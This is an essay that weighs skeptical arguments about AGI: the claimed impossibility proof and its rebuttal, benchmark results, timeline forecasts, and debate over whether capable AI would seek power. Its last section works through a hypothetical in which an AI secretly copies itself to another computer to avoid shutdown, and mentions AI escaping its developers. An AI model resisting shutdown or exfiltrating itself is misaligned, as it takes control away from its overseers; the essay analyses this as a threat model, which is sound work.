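van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia who wants to build humanlike AI by machine learning. They give Ingenia every advantage. There is an endless supply of examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and none of the examples contains an error. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. There is a limit on the size of the finished program, but a suitable program of that size is sure to exist.

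The standard for success is very low. Suppose a situation allows 1,000 possible behaviours, and people might show any of 10 of them. A program that chose at random would look human 1 percent of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat that figure by a small margin, and the method only has to find such a program some of the time. The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d, where *n* is the length of the description of a situation and *d* is a fixed number.

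According to the theorem, this task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as n³. When *n* is 100, n³ is a million steps, while an exponential such as 2^n is about 10^30, more than any computer could carry out.

The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Start with a puzzle that other work has shown to be intractable. You receive a stream of examples, each consisting of a string of bits and a label that is 0 or 1. You also receive a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which.
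2. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Run it on this stream, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples, and repeat the whole process many times. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect one exists. If not, none does.
4. Ingenia's method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Since nothing can, there is no such method.

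Like many results of this kind, it also assumes that certain hard problems have no fast solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but behaves wrongly in an enormous number of situations. They apply this to whole abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to complete minds. If engineers could build the parts and put them together quickly, they argue, they could build the whole quickly too, which the theorem forbids.

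The problem is in the second step. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that Ingenia's method is supposed to learn human behaviour, but the proof runs it on a stream that may have nothing to do with people. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, people who play chess nearly always make legal moves. A learning method that exploited this structure could succeed with people and fail on the puzzle, and its failure would then be no evidence about whether a perfect program exists.

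The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every stream of examples that a fast process could generate. Computer scientists have known a similar result since the 1980s. Like the "no free lunch" theorems, the proof has little bearing on the tasks people care about.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof must be flawed by replacing human behaviour with an easy task, such as saying whether the average brightness of a picture is above or below the middle of the scale. The proof doesn't depend on what the examples are about, so the same steps would "prove" that no machine can learn this task, even though a machine obviously can.

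Guerzhoy thinks that a successful version of the proof would have to define humanlike behaviour precisely and then show that some interesting part of it can't be learned. Showing that some human behaviour can't be learned would not be enough, because people can carry out almost any procedure with pencil and paper. For example, if someone encrypts a message with a secret random key, no machine could learn to predict the result from examples. But another person couldn't predict it either, and nobody would say that this person lacked general intelligence. The proof would also have to allow for the fact that some learning methods suit some kinds of data particularly well, as certain networks suit photographs.

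Even a successful proof of this kind would show only how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, not whether the situations people actually face are complex enough to be a problem. The low standard for success, which van Rooij and colleagues present as a strength, also makes their conclusion hard to believe. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test, and although its judges may have been too easy to fool, a model that chose its replies no better than chance would have produced gibberish.

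In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If no physical process could do this in a feasible time, then either something exponentially unlikely happened here or the hard problems are easier than most computer scientists think. This is a good reply to the claim that no method could work, but it is much weaker support for today's methods, since evolution took billions of years and a whole planet.

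Guerzhoy's rebuttal came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof. He claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn to be humanlike.

### What researchers thought in early 2025

Skeptics can also cite the opinions of other researchers. A March 2025 panel report, AAAI (2025), included a survey on whether "scaling up" current AI approaches could lead to AGI. According to Landymore in *Tip the Scales*, 76 percent of respondents thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

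There were 475 respondents, so about 360 people gave one of those answers. The Decoder reports that 67 percent of respondents were academics and 53 percent were from North America. Another 19 percent worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Companies build most of the largest models, so their staff may know things that academics don't, but they also have more reason to be optimistic.

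The survey question covered all current approaches, not just language models, which makes the skeptical majority more striking. But people who thought the whole approach was a dead end and people who thought it needed one more good idea could both answer "unlikely", and the second group might have expected AGI within a few years. The question also had no deadline. The survey is decent evidence that in early 2025 most of these researchers didn't think scaling would be enough, but it doesn't show what they would say after seeing the results of the following eighteen months.

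### The results since then

Some of those results bear directly on Marcus's claim about unfamiliar tasks. Chollet designed the ARC tests to be fairly easy for people but hard for machines that rely on what they have seen before. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent in July 2026.

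ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them. The best AI system scored about half a percent when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software the foundation uses to compare companies' models. The foundation also reported a score of 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long game.

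These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Marcus's objection, which is that systems built on language models can't work out a new rule from a few examples. They are also weak evidence against the compounding error argument, because a player who can't recover from mistakes would do badly in a game that takes many moves. They provide almost no evidence about learning over months.

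Landgrebe and Smith's general reply to results like these is that test scores are poor evidence of ability. Models train on so much of the internet that they have often seen the questions. In one study they cite, researchers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, and some commercial models could guess it. They also mention Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous answers from two models. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith attribute these problems to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

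Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored nearly 80 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found that 59.4 percent had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

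Landgrebe and Smith treat both findings as reasons to think the models are worse than they look. But while remembering a solution raises a model's score, a faulty test that rejects a correct solution lowers it. They also cite SWE-bench Pro, which uses some code that isn't publicly available. Leading models scored about 23 percent on it when it came out, compared with more than 70 percent for similar models on the older test. As they admit, the new problems were longer and harder, so memory explains only part of the difference, and nobody can say how much.

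Memorisation is less likely to explain a high score on the ARC tests, because the foundation keeps the scored puzzles off the internet. Goodhart's law may still apply, since a company can generate millions of similar puzzles and train its models on those. A high score might then show skill at ARC puzzles rather than at unfamiliar problems in general.

A skeptic could therefore compare the first scores on each test rather than the latest ones. Early scores on ARC-AGI-2 were around 3 percent, and the best first score on ARC-AGI-3 was even lower, although models had improved a great deal in between. This would fit the theory that models don't get better at dealing with novelty, and that developers just catch up with each new test. But the designers want each new test to be hard for existing models, so a low first score is almost guaranteed. For a fairer comparison, someone would have to choose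 new tasks because people find them manageable, without checking whether models fail them, and then count only each model's first attempt. If the gap between models and people on those attempts shrank from year to year, the skeptic's theory would be hard to defend.

### What counts as a current method

Astra's two scores differed by 37 percentage points because of the software around the model, which was the same both times. A skeptic might say that the model couldn't play the games properly without special help. An enthusiast might reply that people also do better with a notebook, and that what matters is what the whole system can do. Both know what happened, so they disagree here about whether the software is part of the "method". It is still an open factual question whether the same software helps with tasks its designers didn't have in mind.

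The word "scaling" causes similar trouble. Around 2020, it usually meant training a bigger network on more text. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also let models reason at length before answering, give them tools for searching the web and running programs, and select the best of many attempts. All of these methods tend to work better with more computing power, so people call them scaling too.

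This makes it hard to say who has been right so far. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. A language model that writes a program, runs it and reads the output is arguably such a combination. Marcus and an enthusiast for scaling could each count its success as support for their own view.

The alternatives that skeptics propose can also overlap with current methods. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend world models and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts. Language models already learn this way, by predicting the next token. If the next major advance comes from a system that predicts video as well as text, LeCun could classify it as a world model and OpenAI as a bigger language model.

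Suppose a skeptic says language models will never run a business, and then a language model with a memory, a web browser and a team of copies runs one. If the skeptic can reply that this is no longer a language model, method denial becomes impossible to refute. The reply may be true, but then the original claim was about a machine that nobody was planning to build.

To keep the claim testable, a skeptic should say in advance which parts the system may have, what it has to do, and how well. For example, a skeptic might predict that no system whose weights stay fixed after training will learn an unfamiliar office job over six months as well as a typical new employee, whatever notes, tools and search its developers add. If such a system succeeded, the prediction would be wrong, even if the system relied on its notes. The prediction would still stand if a system succeeded by adjusting its own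 weights every night, but that would give little support to the view that AGI is impossible, or even that it needs a completely new kind of machine.

Enthusiasts also need to say what would prove them wrong. No number of failures would refute the claim that current methods will produce AGI with enough scaling, because an enthusiast can always say that more computing power is needed. To make the claim testable, enthusiasts would have to say how much computing power they think it will take, and agree to give up the claim if a system with that much falls short.

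## The claim that it is far off

Method denial leaves the date of AGI open, so the claim that it is far off needs its own evidence.

### From centuries to a decade

Skeptics used to say AGI was centuries away. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, once doubted that it would arrive "in the next couple of centuries". In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the economist Robin Hanson estimated that AGI would take about a century if people learned to copy a human brain into a computer, and two to four centuries if they didn't. Scientific American's column *In the Year 9595* also put it centuries away, and expressed distrust of anyone who predicts that the biggest event in history will happen in their own lifetime. Such a prediction is good reason to suspect wishful thinking, but that suspicion is little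 help in estimating the date, because AGI would arrive in someone's lifetime whenever it came.

Estimates have fallen a long way since then. In 2023, Hofstadter told an interviewer that part of him said five years and part said twenty. Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning team, said in 2015 that the danger from AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, according to *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*. In February 2026, he said AGI was "many decades away", according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026).

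In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that AGI was about ten years off. Fortune (2025) called this a "sobering assessment" and said it had sent shockwaves through the industry. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he had chosen a decade rather than one year or fifty, Karpathy said he was going by intuition after about 15 years of watching people make predictions (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He was imagining an AI system you could hire like an employee or an intern. The systems of the time couldn't use a computer well enough or remember what you told them, and he thought those problems were hard but solvable.

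This matters when skeptics answer safety advocates by saying AGI is far off. If AGI were two centuries away, we could reasonably leave most of the worrying to our descendants. If it is a decade away, a child who started school this year will still be a teenager when it arrives. Many safety advocates would call that soon, so someone who accepts Karpathy's estimate rejects only the versions of their second premise, that people may build AGI soon, that assume shorter timelines.

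### Different machines, different dates

In January 2026, Elon Musk said that AGI would arrive that year. In February, Ng said it was "many decades" away. In March, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said "I think we've achieved AGI".

According to The Verge Today's *Jensen Huang Nvidia AGI* (2026), Huang was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had defined AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Ng meant a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, such as learning to drive a truck or writing a PhD thesis. A program could run a successful software company without being able to learn to drive, so Huang and Ng could both be right. Ng thinks some businesses have made the definition of AGI easier to meet, and he proposed his own test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026).

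We can estimate how much the definition of AGI affects forecasts by comparing two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which similar people answer. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The easier question requires a single system that can, among other things, do well on the maths section of an American university entrance exam and explore every room of an old Atari game. The harder one requires a system that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions and pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. The extra requirements add about four years to the forecast, presumably in part because of the robotics, which many definitions of AGI leave out.

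The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates from its panel of experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median estimate was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, their median year was 2050.

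It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI in 2050", but that leaves out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't arrive this century. The chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or about 40 percent. This is only approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. The date by which AGI is as likely as not must be later than 2050, since the experts would have to be 62.5 percent sure of it on the assumption that it arrives this century (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). They were also predicting when a panel would agree, and a panel can take a while to agree about AGI even after the machine exists.

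So the institute's experts and the Metaculus forecasters are at least 18 years apart. Their different definitions explain some of the gap, but if requiring a robot and a tougher Turing test adds only four years, it's hard to believe that a higher standard for office work adds all the rest. The two groups probably also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

A survey by the research group AI Impacts gives another reason for caution. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*.

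| When will machines be able to do... | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|
| every task? | 2027 | 2047 |
| every occupation? | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Instead it is 69 years later. One likely explanation is that the second group was first asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think of difficulties that "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the gap doesn't reflect a disagreement about AI between the two groups. If a change of wording can move the median by 69 years, nobody should put much weight on the exact date. PYMNTS described the forecasts as coming from an October 2025 study, but the respondents gave their answers two years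 before that.

If we avoided the terms "AGI" and "far off" and asked people to predict what machines will be able to do by a given year, Huang and Ng would have less to argue about. But forecasters would still disagree about whether AI systems will keep taking on longer tasks, whether they will speed up AI research, and how quickly businesses will use them.

### The length of task that AI can finish

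METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the length of task that it has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person, not how long the model can run.

This horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR put it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months since 2019. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, and other estimates from 2026 put the doubling time at about four months.

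We can work out what would happen if the trend continued. Getting from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings (16 × 2^7 = 2,048). Starting from spring 2026, the waits would be:

| Task length | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 1.1 years | 2.0 years | 3.4 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 2.3 years | 4.1 years | 7.0 years |

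Even if progress slowed to one doubling of task length a year, models would succeed at year-long tasks half the time by 2033. Someone who thinks AGI is many decades away has to believe that the trend will nearly stop, or that these are the wrong tasks to measure.

The growth in AI time horizons could well slow down. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that the revenue of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was growing at an annualised rate of 8,400 percent. At that rate it would reach the size of the world economy in 2028, which nobody expects. Developers have lengthened the horizon partly by spending more on computing power each year, and they can't keep multiplying their spending either. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". METR warns that its current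 tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so we don't know whether the trend has continued since spring 2026.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. If a model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task, as in LeCun's formula for compounding errors, a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours means an 80 percent horizon of about 5 hours and a 99 percent horizon of about 14 minutes. Few employers would accept that level of reliability from an accountant. But on the same assumption the three horizons grow in proportion, so a model with a 50 percent horizon of a working year would have a 99 percent horizon of about 29 hours.

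A more serious doubt is that most of METR's tasks are clean, meaning that they have a clear goal and a computer can check the result, while a lot of real work is messy. Customers change their minds, suppliers don't reply, and it may take months to find out whether a decision was right. Researchers have tried to measure how well AI copes with messy work by having it run simulated vending machines, organise live events, and manage a real café and a real shop, including the staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin calls these odd experiments the best attempts so far, and considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. A forecast of many decades will be hard to defend if AI gets better at running the café at anything like the rate it improves on METR's tasks. But if it keeps getting better at programming and no better at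 managing staff, we can infer very little about AGI from the table above.

### Faster research, slower offices

Short timelines often depend on the idea that AI will speed up its own development. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its software in May 2026. In September, the company said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make that estimate.

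Neither figure measures how much faster the research is going. Suppose writing code takes 40 percent of the time on a project. If AI did all of it instantly, the project would still take 60 percent as long, so it would be only about 1.7 times as fast. To speed it up much more, AI would also have to take over the rest, such as deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases aren't many, but they suggest that judgement was still holding the agents back in mid-2026. If that changes, AI could do close to 100 percent of the work in the example instead of 40 percent, and the speed-up would no longer have the same limit.

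Adoption by businesses has been slower. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on their profits stayed at 37 percent. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern in software, estimating that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of releases by only 30 percent.

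This could mean that companies take years to reorganise around a new tool, as factories did with electric motors. Or it could mean that AI still can't do the parts of the job that come after the code. Only the second explanation supports the claim that AGI is far off, unless AGI is defined by its effect on the economy. Karpathy, for instance, expects annual growth to stay at the 2 percent of the last 250 years even with AGI. Someone who agrees with him can believe that AGI will arrive in the 2030s and that most offices will be slow to change.

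Which of these a skeptic is predicting also matters for safety. Slow adoption gives workers more time to adjust, but it gives much less protection against a system that escapes from its developer's computers, because an escape could happen before any customer had bought the system.

### Decades or years?

The best case for a long wait starts with what AI systems still can't do. They don't learn much on the job, they are less reliable than a good employee, and nobody has shown that success on clean tasks carries over to messy ones. Each of these problems might take ten years to fix, and some may have to be fixed in order. Experts also have a record of being too optimistic. In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need radiologists. Karpathy recalls that he and others at OpenAI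 tried to build agents that used a mouse and keyboard, but they were years too early because nobody yet had a language model to build them on. The next attempt may also lack something it needs.

The best argument that AGI is near is that people who predicted slow progress have recently been wrong more often than those who predicted fast progress, on measures chosen in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent results on AI tests suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This evidence should sway people who think AGI is far off, though it comes mainly from clean tasks. It also makes the experts' estimate of 40 percent by 2050 seem more likely to be too low than too high.

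Karpathy's own experience is often cited on this side. In October 2025, he told Patel that agents "just don't work". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), he wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand in November and left about 80 percent of it to agents in December. The Decoder calls this a complete reversal, but he had also told Patel that he used agents every day and found them extremely impressive. He said they didn't work as a replacement for an employee. In the later post, he still advised people to watch agents "like a hawk", and compared their mistakes to those of a hasty junior developer. One of the obstacles behind his ten-year estimate had shrunk much faster than he expected, but others, such as the lack of lasting memory, remained. He didn't give a new date for AGI.

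Forecasters changed their minds more than once in this period. Wiblin made a video explaining why many experts' timelines had grown longer over the previous year, but by the time he released it they were getting shorter again. People who revise their dates this often can't know them very precisely. But it is now hard to justify confidence that AGI is more than a few decades away. The arguments for a long wait give reasons why progress might slow down, but they don't show that it will.

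### Is it too early to worry?

Andrew Ng thought that if AGI is far off, there is no point in working on its danger now. In 2015, he compared such work to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", which might be a terrible problem one day, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". In a later answer, republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that we hadn't even landed on Mars yet, and that fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to spend resources on a phantom.

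Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. In his book *Human Compatible*, as TIME recounts, aliens email humanity to warn that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and get an automatic out-of-office reply. He also thinks the comparison with Mars is misleading, because companies are putting enormous resources into more capable AI, whereas nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. A closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

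Russell is right that AGI being far off doesn't by itself justify waiting. If we needed 24 years to learn how to control AGI and started today, we would finish in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures put the chance that AGI would arrive before then at 40 percent. A skeptic who wants to wait therefore has to estimate how long the preparations will take, and the Mars comparison doesn't include an estimate.

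But Ng's remark also contains a better argument, about whether early safety work is useful, which the asteroid comparison doesn't refute. We know what asteroids are made of and how they move, so engineers can start work on deflecting one. In 2015, nobody knew what an AGI would be made of. Early work on the safety of an unknown machine might easily have been wasted, just as someone in 1900 could have done little about computer viruses. This argument gets weaker as AI systems become more like the ones people worry about. Researchers can now run experiments on systems that make plans, write software and use tools.

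Later events have also weakened Ng's reasons for optimism. He wrote that almost all the value of deep learning came from training on examples labelled by people, and that such examples were scarce. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data, but said nobody could predict when it would come. Language models, which learn mostly from unlabelled text, turned out to be that breakthrough. If its timing was unpredictable, nobody had good grounds for saying that AGI was hundreds of years away.

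### How much time would a new paradigm buy?

Some skeptics now combine doubts about the method with the claim that AGI is far off. They say that language models can't become AGI, and that we needn't worry yet because AGI needs a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, and asks how long the new paradigm would take.

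He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual mathematical form, if the current paradigm is *a* years old, the chance that a new one of the same importance arrives within the next *t* years is

P = t / (a + t)

The chance reaches 50 percent when *t* equals *a*, and 25 percent when *t* is a third of *a*. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so a new idea of that importance has a 25 percent chance of arriving within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning from 2010, so an idea of that size has the same chance of arriving within a little over five years. The formula can also be applied to the multi-layer neural network, from 1967, which is on his list of landmarks.

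| New idea as important as | Age in 2026 | 25 percent chance within | 50 percent chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer networks | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs another discovery as big as deep learning should give it a 25 percent chance within about five years. He doesn't expect a long delay between that discovery and AGI. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have.

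His argument works well against anyone who thinks that "it needs a new paradigm" means "it is a long way off", but it doesn't justify his figure of 25 percent. The formula estimates when somebody will have *an* idea as important as deep learning, which needn't be the idea that AGI requires. Deep learning was a revolution that didn't produce AGI, at least by the skeptics' standards. If AGI needs two more such ideas, or one particular idea, the wait will probably be longer. A skeptic who thinks the field took a wrong turn in the 1960s can use the same rule to get a median of 59 years, as the last row shows.

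Alexander also argues that if scaling stopped working, companies would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already had, and progress would then continue at the old rate. This is possible, but it assumes one of those alternatives works. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten disagreed about the most popular candidate, a system that keeps learning after its developers release it. One thought companies could build such a system now but have little reason to, since they replace their models every few months. Another thought it would need a different design from the start. A third pointed out that an assistant that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person would be useless, because you would have to correct it hundreds of times before it changed its behaviour.

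Another reader objected that some people argue for precautions because even a 10 or 25 percent chance of AGI is too high, then live as though it were certain, giving up artistic projects or moving donations from hungry children to AI research. The complaint is fair when the same person does both, since a 25 percent estimate leaves a 75 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive in that time. But it doesn't affect the case for the precautions. Someone who gives AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2031 can consistently want governments to pay for safety research now and still save for a pension.

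## The claim that capable AI could not do great harm

Someone who accepts that AGI is possible, and even that it is near, can still deny that it would be dangerous. But the people most often accused of danger denial, which strictly means ruling out a catastrophe, hold different views. We can divide these roughly into four:

1. Capable AI cannot do serious harm.
2. It can, but only as a tool in human hands.
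3. It can, but not to the point of wiping out humanity.
4. It might do any of this, but our attention belongs elsewhere.

### Who holds which view

It is hard to find anyone who says in print that capable AI cannot do serious harm. The psychologist Steven Pinker comes closest in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He writes that an AGI that tried to seize power without human help would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". He says that once we put such fantasies aside, AI is like any other technology, and the problem he takes most seriously is what to do about people who lose their jobs to it. But he also says nobody can promise there will never be a cataclysm, and that "this writing contains no such assurance". The comparison with other technologies is only modestly reassuring, since they include nuclear weapons, and Pinker counts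 nuclear war among the serious threats.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador think AI is dangerous as a tool. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), they say that people will almost certainly turn AI into a weapon, and that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight World War III. But they insist that "the robots will remain under our command". Since a third world war would be a catastrophe, LeCun and Zador do not strictly deny that AI could do great harm, only that the machines would start the war.

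Others object mainly to talk of extinction. LeCun has done so too, telling the Financial Times that fears of AI wiping out the human race were "preposterous", according to Business Insider. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue more cautiously, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, that nobody has yet given a sound argument that superintelligent AI threatens our existence, but they accept that highly capable AI could do very significant damage, perhaps on a catastrophic scale.

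Hanna and Bender are as scornful of people who fear a "robot god" as of people who hope for one, because both groups neglect present problems. They mention Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said we shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Like the Distraction Argument, their complaint is about priorities, and they don't claim that AI is safe. Neither do Gebru and Torres, who think nobody can properly test an undefined system.

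So hardly anyone defends danger denial as strictly defined. People disagree about whether an AI system could do great harm that nobody ordered, and about how great the harm could be.

### Why would a machine want power?

Pinker argues that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He says their fear makes about as much sense as worrying that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. In his account, humans are both clever and domineering because natural selection, which is competitive, gave us both traits. An engineered machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

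LeCun and Zador make the same argument with real animals. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals, and they live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Males do fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. LeCun and Zador add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

They are probably right that intelligence doesn't bring an instinct to dominate. But the argument that most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown doesn't assume one. Russell's example, which Müller and Cannon quote, is a robot told to fetch coffee. It "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so it has a reason to stay switched on even if its designers never gave it a wish to survive. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a computer whose goal was to play the best possible chess. It might work out that more computing power and a secure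 supply of electricity would help it play better, and that killing its opponents would stop them from beating it.

The two sides agree here more than they seem to think. Pinker says that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which many safety advocates rely on, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. These are nearly the same claim. From it, Pinker infers that a clever machine needn't want power, and Bostrom infers that it needn't want anything we would approve of. Both inferences are correct, so the orthogonality thesis can't settle whether such a machine would be dangerous.

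Some tasks give a system more reason to resist shutdown than others. Suppose a system is working on a year-long project, and there is a 10 percent chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. It could cut that chance to 1 percent by secretly copying itself to another computer, but the attempt would have a 3 percent chance of ruining the project. Making the copy would therefore raise its chance of finishing from 90 percent to about 96 percent (0.97 × 0.99). A robot that needs two minutes to fetch some coffee, and is unlikely to be interrupted, would gain almost nothing from such a plan. So the argument is much more worrying for systems that pursue long projects than for those that do short jobs and stop. The argument also depends on the system giving no weight to its operators' wishes, which its developers would try to change.

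LeCun and Zador think developers will succeed, because "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it". They mention Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being. The example is odd because Asimov's stories are about robots that misconstrue the laws, as Mitchell (2019), also a skeptic, notes at the start of *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*.

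Pinker also rejects AI versions of the King Midas story, in which a machine does what we asked for and not what we meant. He thinks they refute themselves because they require people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand an instruction.

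His point about the AI's stupidity works against the simplest versions of the story. Today's language models understand "kill the light", or at least respond as if they do. But a system can understand what we meant and still do something else, just as a tax lawyer can know what Parliament intended and find a loophole anyway. His point about human foolishness depends on how careful AI companies are, and some evidence from 2026 reflects poorly on them.

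### Is intelligence the same as power?

Even a machine that sought power might not get any. Pinker borrows an argument from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who asks us to imagine being a superintelligent AI that has just designed a faster chip to run on. Making the chip would still take a factory, enormous amounts of energy, and materials from all over the world. Pinker also cites HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*, which an astronaut disables with a screwdriver.

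In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the point more generally. They say that "slippery concepts" such as superintelligence have clouded our thinking (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). They prefer to talk about *capability*, which is what a system can do, and *power*, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. Our brains are much the same as those of people ten thousand years ago, but we have much more power because we have better tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control over advanced AI, and a growing share of human work to consist of exercising that control.

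Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, also computer scientists, argued in 2022 that extra intelligence helps less and less as plans get longer because the world is so unpredictable, much as a far better computer extends a reliable weather forecast by only a few days. So an AI with a thirty-year plan might have little advantage over people who used AI tools for short tasks and made the long-term decisions themselves.

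This is a good argument against the idea that a single machine could outwit everybody for decades. It is less reassuring about attacks that take a week, because even on this argument, machines may be much better than people at short tasks, and destroying something usually takes less foresight than running it.

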